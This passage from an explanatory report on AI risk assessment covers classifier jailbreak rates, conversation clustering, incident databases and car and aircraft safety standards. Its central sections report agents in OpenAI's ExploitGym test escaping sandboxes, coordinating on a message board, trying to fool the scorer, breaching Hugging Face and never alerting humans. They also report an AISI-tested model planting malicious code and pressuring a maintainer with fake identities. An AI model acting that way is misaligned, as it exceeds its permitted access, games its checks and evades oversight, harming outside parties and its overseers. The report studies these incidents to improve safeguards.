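Attackers later got past this design because each classifier examined only one side of the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and reply together. They then reduced the computation needed by screening all traffic with a simpler check. In the final version, this check is a "probe", a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier.

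The table compares the designs. A jailbreak counted as "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
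| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The evidence for large savings is convincing, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. One success in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 28 per million, which is higher than the 19 per million for the oldest design. The designs also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and much effort, found jailbreaks that worked against the third design on the whole set of questions.

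The refusal rate of 0.05 percent amounts to 500 refusals per million queries, but it doesn't show how many of the refused users were honest. If only a handful of them wanted a weapon, nearly all the refusals were mistakes. Anthropic accepts some of these mistakes because the harm could be severe. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent.

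A constitution also determines what a classifier ignores. Anthropic's rules for its cybersecurity classifiers exclude fraud and scams without malware, although other classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. A shop therefore couldn't rely on the cybersecurity classifiers to stop refund fraud. A longer list of topics wouldn't necessarily help. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier built from 2,940 subcategories that cover topics including fraud, but a classifier that reads only text can't detect a forged return if the customer's message looks honest.

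Another option is a model that reads a policy each time it checks something. If the shop added a risk to its register, it could add a paragraph to the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI released two such models. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger one matched the correct answer on every policy at once for 46.3 percent of test inputs. This is a strict measure, and the much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that reading a policy every time is too slow and expensive for all traffic.

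Classifiers often perform poorly on harms that nobody has described. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that LlavaGuard, an image classifier trained on several versions of a policy, still could not recognise harmful categories outside its fixed list. *UniGuard* (2026) tested whether adding written policies to a text classifier's training would help more broadly. The classifier's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same policy collection but barely changed on two other tests.

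A more general instruction can catch some of these cases when the harm is obvious to any reader. Sumers and colleagues told their summarising model to flag plainly harmful activity even if the specification didn't mention it, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

### Finding uses that nobody listed

A company can also group similar conversations and look at what the groups contain. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool of the same name that does this. A language model first summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task, leaving out private details. Software then converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones. Finally, a model names each group and arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented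 conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct broad category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the refund shop could analyse a whole year of its conversations for roughly $490.

Clio exposed a network of accounts generating spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. Clio also helped Anthropic find people who were reselling access to Claude without permission. A similar search might show the refund team that forty supposedly unrelated customers had described empty parcels in the same words. The register would then need an entry for groups of accounts working together, since its existing entry covers only a single dishonest customer.

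Clusters can also suggest new tests for existing monitors. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' decisions with a second model's ratings of how concerning each cluster was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic's rules already prohibited those translations, so the fault was in the classifiers rather than the rules.

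Clustering finds patterns across many conversations, so it would probably miss the one in which the refund agent gives someone's address to their violent former partner. The results also depend on which aspect of the conversations analysts choose to summarise. If they group the shop's conversations by task, they won't learn that the agent favours customers who write fluent English.

Outside researchers may ask different questions. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). That month Anthropic published results from teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team chose its own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations. Some of the resulting groups of conversations revealed breaches of Anthropic's rules. The company published most of these groups but withheld details of how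 users had evaded its safeguards.

Reports from users and paid testers can reveal single cases that clustering misses. During the trials of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly raised an alarm, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through. This made it seem that a tester had defeated the classifiers completely. The register would list this risk as "the alarm works but the block comes late", and a test of the classifier alone would not cover it.

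### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many organisations, so the shop can learn from systems it has never used. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew on three such databases to study 1,331 incidents involving children. The refund register has no entry for a child who uses a parent's account, and even a brief look at those incidents might prompt the shop to add one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) suggests a more systematic check. It matched 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to the US securities regulator, and recorded whether the filings covered each type of risk. The shop could compare incidents with its own register in the same way, though a matching label wouldn't prove that the entry described the danger adequately.

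These databases are much less useful for estimating how often harm occurs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out six stages before an incident appears in one. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and then whoever maintains the database must find the report and judge it relevant. If half of all incidents passed each stage, the database would contain fewer than 2 percent of them. Dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to be included.

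The published counts reflect this filtering. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9 percent of incidents in one database came from the United States. The number of articles about an incident can also be misleading. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that a single contributor often supplies many of them, and that one such contributor stops when new articles add nothing or time runs out. Trends are unreliable too, because public interest in AI increases reporting while familiarity makes ordinary failures less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this growing under-reporting is probably the larger effect.

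Gradual and hidden harms are especially likely to go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the example of emotional dependence on a chatbot, which seldom produces a single event to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that people may conceal their use of AI at work or university. If the refund agent gradually persuaded thousands of customers to take store credit when the shop owed them cash, newspapers might never write about it.

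AI incident databases are unlikely to be more complete than aviation's reporting systems, which are far older and still have gaps. Of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023, only 57 percent had a published final report, according to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). Pilots also leave minor incidents unreported because they fear blame.

One credible report is enough reason to add a risk to the register, but a lack of reports is a poor reason to remove one. A shop estimating the likelihood of a forged return, for example, would do better to check a random sample of its own returns against the warehouse shelves, including returns that raised no alarm, than to rely on reports.

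## Risks created by the tests themselves

An AI system can cause harm while its developers are still testing it, before it has any customers. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without being asked to, and a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried, also unasked, to plant malicious code in a public software project.

To find out the most a model can do, testers have to make the test more dangerous than ordinary use. They switch off the filters that block harmful requests, because a model that refuses to attack a practice system would score the same as one that can't. This leaves the model with fewer restraints than any customer's version. They also give it tools, because real attackers have them, and these give it more ways to act. Finally, they set tasks hard enough to find its limit, which it may be unable to complete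 by permitted means.

Testing could create risks even for the refund shop, for example if it has a second AI agent play the dishonest warehouse employee and tells it to keep trying until a refund comes through. Before starting, the team could write a short risk register for the test itself.

| Test condition | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent has no $50 limit | It sends real money for bags that never came back | Connect it to a dummy payment system |
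| The team uses a copy of the customer database | The agent emails real customers about invented returns | Replace every address in the copy with the team's own |
| The attacking agent must keep trying | When forgery fails, it guesses a real password and edits the live records | Cut its connection to the live system, and let it report that it is stuck |
| The team turns off the fraud alarms | Nobody notices any of this | Keep the alarms on, but stop them from blocking refunds |

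These precautions take little effort, but a team that assessed only the finished product would have no reason to think of them. The US military requires someone to accept a system's risks before people are exposed to them, in tests as well as in use. AI companies focused more on release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reached the "High" capability threshold needed safeguards before release, and one that reached the next threshold, "Critical", also needed them during development.

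### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that such results help it choose safeguards before a release. It therefore ran the test without its usual filters and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

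Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer without direct access to the internet. Agents sometimes needed extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal service. The company designed its controls to prevent uncontrolled outside connections, visits to forbidden sites and gaps in the record of what a model did online. It balanced strictness against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, which didn't include agents in separate runs working together. An STPA control diagram would have shown every agent connected to the same service, which might have prompted someone to ask what one agent could leave there for another.

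The behaviour began in training. In May, agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach tried to get onto the internet, and one left a note in the shared service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. Staff saw several signs of this before the break-in.

| Date | Sign | Response |
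|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board and its significance |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
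| 4–5 July | The service crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover | OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes |

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own models until 20 July, after another alarm. By then the agents had also entered OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

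The software repairs of early July closed the routes that the agents had used to leave their sandboxes, but left the agents with the same tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out. A risk analysis at that point would have covered why the agents were trying to leave. If they did so because they were stuck, they would probably look for another route once the first had closed, so restarting the same test was unsafe without closer supervision. The people who approved the restart also needed to know what another team had seen in May. They could have learned this from a risk register for the test, shared between the teams.

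### Tasks that nobody had solved

OpenAI had given many of the agents tasks that may have no solution. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

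Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. So hard tasks and long reasoning, which help reveal a model's full ability, also made the test more dangerous.

The figures alone can't show that impossible tasks set off the break-in, because an unsolved task might just be very hard. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which makes it more likely that these tasks set off the break-in. Out of tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 used the main board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents often recognised in their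 written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

The attack gained the agents nothing. Many had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. If OpenAI had told the agents so, they would have had less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could then have cheated to get a high score that was weak evidence of their hacking ability.

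METR's investigation can't establish why OpenAI missed the warnings. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the earlier signs in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own response, so public information about them comes mainly from what OpenAI has chosen to publish. The researchers also relied on AI to analyse the transcripts. METR's chief scientist called that analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

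### Safeguards that could have stayed on

OpenAI protects its products with several safeguards that it did not apply to this test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when the company tried them afterwards. Its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. Giving the model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which it used on many training runs and most internal coding but not on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

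Some of these safeguards would have spoiled the measurement. A filter that blocks attacks on software would make ExploitGym pointless, and instructions to be cautious might lower a model's score. But a monitor that only observes the model and raises an alarm doesn't change what the model can do. OpenAI could have kept one running and lost results only from runs that someone had good reason to stop.

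The replays probably make the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve how well they recognise this kind of behaviour. An earlier alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff traced an alarm to the right test but let the run continue.

A later case, from September, is better evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet, even though OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening the model's isolation. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

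### Tests at AISI and Anthropic

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces this to a test in which seven models made 122 attempts to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and deliberately given the models internet access, so they didn't need to escape. In 10 of the attempts, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

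Ten of the 122 runs went wrong. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five for that model. That rate may not hold elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI had expected the agents to use the internet to download tools. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also thought a model with safety training did not need an explicit instruction to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that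 AISI had put no restrictions on the agents' network access.

AISI used to allow internet access by default in these tests, but now requires a reason each time. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a run, as well as checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. General security monitoring had detected the July activity only after it happened, although staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

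In four incidents at Anthropic, the testers were mistaken about the test environment. Claude was told in its instructions for a partner's cybersecurity tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The false instruction may have made the incidents worse, because a model that believes every target is simulated has less reason to hold back. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found no others as severe.

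### Permission to run a test

OpenAI has since made changes like AISI's across its research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research, and another before it goes to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because that is when it knows least about how a model will behave.

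OpenAI requires an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A central system, Control Room, can stop any task within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the models it covers stop.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success. The proposal covers training as well as tests, which makes sense because the message board first appeared during training. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise observes that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model.

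OpenAI tests its new precautions by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes. The test is useful only if the models are good at escaping, but models that escape may reach the systems that the sandbox protects. The September guidelines therefore require a safety analysis before anyone runs such a test, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

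### What restricted tests can miss

The changes have delayed research and training. After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use the internet, then decided case by case which could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks, and in mid-August many runs were still waiting for a secure environment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After the September escape, it paused training again until 1 October.

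A more basic problem is that a restricted test may understate what a model can do. Real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and write to their victims. If a model can't do these things in a test, it may get a low score, and its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI gave its agents internet access to avoid this mistake.

The danger is smaller when a model scores high on a restricted test, because the developer gains little from running a riskier one. Suppose a developer adds safeguards if a model can solve 25 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 30 percent without the internet. More tools would be unlikely to make it less capable, so the developer can already decide to add the safeguards. If the model solves only 15 percent, the developer could give it slightly more access under close monitoring, or treat it as if it had crossed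 the threshold. The second choice may add unnecessary safeguards, but it puts nobody outside the company at risk.

Giving a model internet access during a test can also overstate its ability. The ExploitGym agents went online to cheat, and a model that finds the answers there may score well without being able to exploit any vulnerabilities. Isolating the test removes this source of error as well as the danger.

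Testers can recover much of the lost realism. OpenAI can run some experiments on a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet, and AISI is building finer network controls that should let agents fetch tools without contacting strangers. Neither measure would show whether a model can deceive a person into running malicious code. AISI tested this in GPT-6 Astra using simulated people. A model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation, but accepting that uncertainty seems better than testing deception on people who never agreed to take part.

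### What the testers could have foreseen

OpenAI could easily have foreseen that its agents would try to cheat, and that a stuck agent might break out of its test to look for answers. It had studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by unintended means, for about a decade. According to its own records, no model had solved 198 of the tasks. Agents had also escaped from tests before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report, to which OpenAI had contributed models and information. The report covers 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some of them by breaking out of sandboxes.

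The scale of the cooperation was much harder to foresee. A team that found a single note about a missing file in May could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would join an attack in July. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, though the test gave them no reason to do so. AISI similarly says that the kind of deception it saw, which nobody had requested and which arose from pursuing a task, had been largely theoretical until recently.

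Informed observers disagree about how surprising the incident was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls it "exactly what has been predicted". One of the investigators published a personal account in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both reactions are reasonable, since someone can expect a kind of accident without expecting it that summer or on that scale. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If many of the others happened before July, OpenAI had less excuse for being surprised.

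Early signs look clearer in hindsight, and a company that runs tens of thousands of agents will see many oddities that lead nowhere. That may excuse missing the first notes in May. It is a weaker excuse for the unauthorised internet access later that month, and weaker still for the decision on 27 June. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says "should have". For 27 June, "should have" seems right, because responders knew that agents in a test of hacking ability were exchanging messages and moving through the company's network. They could have stopped the run without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, and the main consequence would have been a late test result.

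## Standards and laws that tie testing to a prior risk assessment

Before the incidents of July 2026, the people running the tests decided for themselves how much risk assessment a test needed. Engineers who follow the standards for cars and aircraft have much less choice. They rate each hazard early in a project, and the rating determines how they must test the finished product.

### Cars: three ratings and a grid

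ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It places hazard analysis in the "concept phase", after engineers have described what a system is for but before they design it.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the three scales on which analysts rate each hazard. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure runs from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability) and reflects how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the driver could do little or nothing to prevent the harm.

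Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Hazards below level A get the label QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough. The full grid, which appears in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, is equivalent to adding up the three numbers:

| Severity + exposure + controllability | Level |
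|---|---|
| 10 | D |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | QM |

A hazard rated zero on any scale is excluded from the process. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, only one gives D, and half give QM.

*Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, written for the US government by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, for example, applies the standard's concept phase to two generic steering designs. In electric power steering, a motor assists the driver, but a steering column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. In full steer-by-wire, the only connection is electronic. The team ran HAZOP and STPA separately, then combined the results. They found four hazards for power steering and six for steer-by-wire, with three common to both. One HAZOP entry was a sensor that reads the driver's effort in the wrong direction. STPA's unsafe control actions included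 turning the rear wheels when neither the driver nor any other system had requested it.

The paper gives no ratings, but suppose the steering electronics fail at motorway speed. The crash could kill someone (S3), and people routinely drive at that speed (E4). In the steer-by-wire car, the driver has no way to steer (C3), so the total is 10 and the hazard is rated D. In the car with a column, the steering becomes heavy but still works. An analyst might choose C2, which gives a rating of C, or even C1, which gives a rating of B.

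The rating also depends on the driver's attention. Becker and colleagues distinguish a driver who is watching an automated system closely from one who has stopped paying attention and can't take over at once. The same electronic fault is harder to control in the second case. Similarly, the clerk at the refund shop is a safeguard only when actually reading the claims.

Analysts then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "the car must not lose steering control while moving". The goal's level applies to design, coding and testing, and according to Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, it determines how rigorous the supplier's development steps must be. For software, the standard lists methods and states how strongly it recommends each one at each level. For example, it highly recommends its most thorough code coverage measure only at level D. The hazards also help determine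 what to test. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, used an analysis of this kind to develop test scenarios for electric power steering.

A low rating reduces the work required. Aptiv gives the example of a speedometer that reads zero when the driver sets off. The driver would easily notice and could drive carefully or call a tow truck, so the fault could be rated QM.

The grid determines the level from the three ratings, but the ratings are still judgements. If an analyst decides that most drivers would cope with heavy steering, the level falls and development costs less, so a supplier has a financial reason to be optimistic about drivers. The standard also does not cover dangers that arise without a malfunction, which it leaves to SOTIF.

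### Aircraft: severity sets the test coverage

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, bases its requirements only on how severe a failure would be. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, explains that the system safety process sets a minimum level for each function according to that severity. The level determines which of the standard's objectives the developer has to meet.

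| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Required coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some on board | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Statement |
| D | A slightly smaller safety margin, or inconvenience | 26 | None |
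| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage means the tests run every line. Decision coverage means the tests make every decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The refund shop could use an ordinary program to release payments. Suppose that the program should pay if the return record *and* the warehouse count both show the goods, or if a clerk approves. A programmer types "or" in place of "and", so that a forged record is enough to get the money. A tester tries one request where the record and the count are both in order, and one where nothing is. The program pays the first and refuses the second. That achieves decision coverage, and the mistake goes unnoticed. These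 four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Record shows a return | Count shows the goods | Clerk approves | Should it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The faulty program would pay in the second and third cases, exposing the error. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough, and for a decision with ten conditions, testing 11 of the 1,024 combinations could be enough.

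*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why aviation engineers judge whether they have tested software enough partly by how much of the program's structure their tests have covered. They do this because nobody had found an objective way to measure software quality by testing.

But coverage can't reveal a missing requirement. If nobody at the shop had thought of forged records, the program would have no warehouse check for the tests to cover. DO-178C relies on earlier work to supply the safety requirements. The risk assessment affects the tests in two ways, by setting the level and by determining what the software should do.

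The level depends on the function the software performs, so software reused for a new function may need a higher level. Under EASA's guidance, developers must check whether the original level is high enough and, if it isn't, do the extra work that the higher level requires. They must also resolve any safety problems that arose in earlier use. A similar rule for AI would require further tests before the shop could connect a bank account to a model that a supplier had tested as a writing assistant.

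### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft standards prescribe methods rather than requiring proof that the software rarely fails. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not provide that proof for the most critical software.

They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is:

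10 hours ÷ −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

To estimate the failure rate, testers have to run the system until it fails at least once. Running several copies at the same time shortens the wait in proportion to their number.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

An estimate based on a single failure would still be very uncertain, so a convincing test would take even longer. By the 3/*n* rule, even a test without failures would have to run for three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft, to show a rate below one failure in a billion flight-hours.

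Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1 percent by the sixth recorded stage of repair. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

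The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as 1 percent if they tend to fail on the same inputs. In the best-known experiment, researchers gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers can't rule out shared failures in a highly reliable system, because they could run it for a century without seeing one.

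Engineers therefore had to either accept a less demanding target or stop trying to prove the failure rate by experiment. Aviation standards in effect do the second for software. Developers follow a more demanding process when failure would be worse, in the reasonable belief that this leaves fewer errors, but nobody has shown by experiment that Level A work achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

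AI developers are in a somewhat better position, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and their targets are often less extreme. To show that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in 100 million, a company would need about 300 million independent test conversations without a failure. At one cent each, these would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford. But the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested, so the company would still need risk scenarios to choose which attacks to test.

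### The sequence in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced abilities and could cause large-scale harm. Companies can choose to sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and use it to show that they comply, though following it is not conclusive proof. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The chapter covers models rather than the products built on them, so the refund shop would have no duties under it, though the company that supplied its model might.

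Commitment 2 is about identification. A signatory compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider past incidents, near misses and information about similar models, then decide which of the risks are systemic. It must always include four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
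- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The signatory then writes scenarios for every risk it has identified. Because of the fixed list, no signatory can comply while leaving its risk register empty. The signatory must still recognise for itself any other risk its model could pose, such as large-scale discrimination.

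Under Commitment 3, the signatory analyses each risk by gathering background information, evaluating the model, building a risk model from the scenarios, estimating how likely and severe the harm is, and monitoring the model after release. An appendix ties the tests directly to the scenarios by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario. A few simple prompts from an untrained tester might meet this requirement if the company's scenario involves only amateurs, but would not if it involves a skilled criminal group.

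Commitment 4 allows the signatory to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. For each of the four fixed risks, the signatory must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It adds a safety margin because, for example, the tests may have missed some of the model's ability or attackers may get around the safeguards. If it doesn't find the risks acceptable, it must add safeguards and restrict or withhold the model as necessary, then repeat the identification, analysis and decision. Starting again from identification makes sense because a safeguard can create a new risk. For example, if the refund shop required a clerk to approve every payment, forgers would have a reason to bribe the clerk.

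### Loops in the Code

A signatory can start testing before it finishes its list of risks. Its evaluations must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It uses what it learns from monitoring in the next round of risk identification, and the parts of the analysis may overlap. During development, it runs lighter tests at "trigger points", such as dates, amounts of computing power or the moment a model gains a new tool. A worrying result can lead to a broader assessment or a full one. The signatory must carry out the full process at least before release, and again if events seriously undermine the original case for accepting the risk.

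Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes testing part of risk identification by requiring companies to carry out adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The Code of Practice places risk identification before testing, but still recognizes that tests can reveal risks.

A company doesn't have to arrange outside evaluations of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The company must also have looked for new risk scenarios and not reasonably foreseen any that are materially different. A company that is bad at identifying scenarios could therefore qualify for less outside scrutiny, although it probably needs more. The benchmark condition reduces this problem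 but doesn't remove it, because a new danger may come from a tool or a use that the benchmarks don't cover.

### Other rules and models used only inside a company

The other main AI rules connect risk identification to testing less firmly.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities. In Map, organisations describe the system's context and identify its risks. In Measure, they choose ways to measure those risks, starting with the most significant, and record any that they can't or won't measure. Manage includes deciding whether to proceed with the system. NIST expects most users to start with Map after setting up Govern, but lets them work in any order. The framework is voluntary, and organisations can apply it to internal models.

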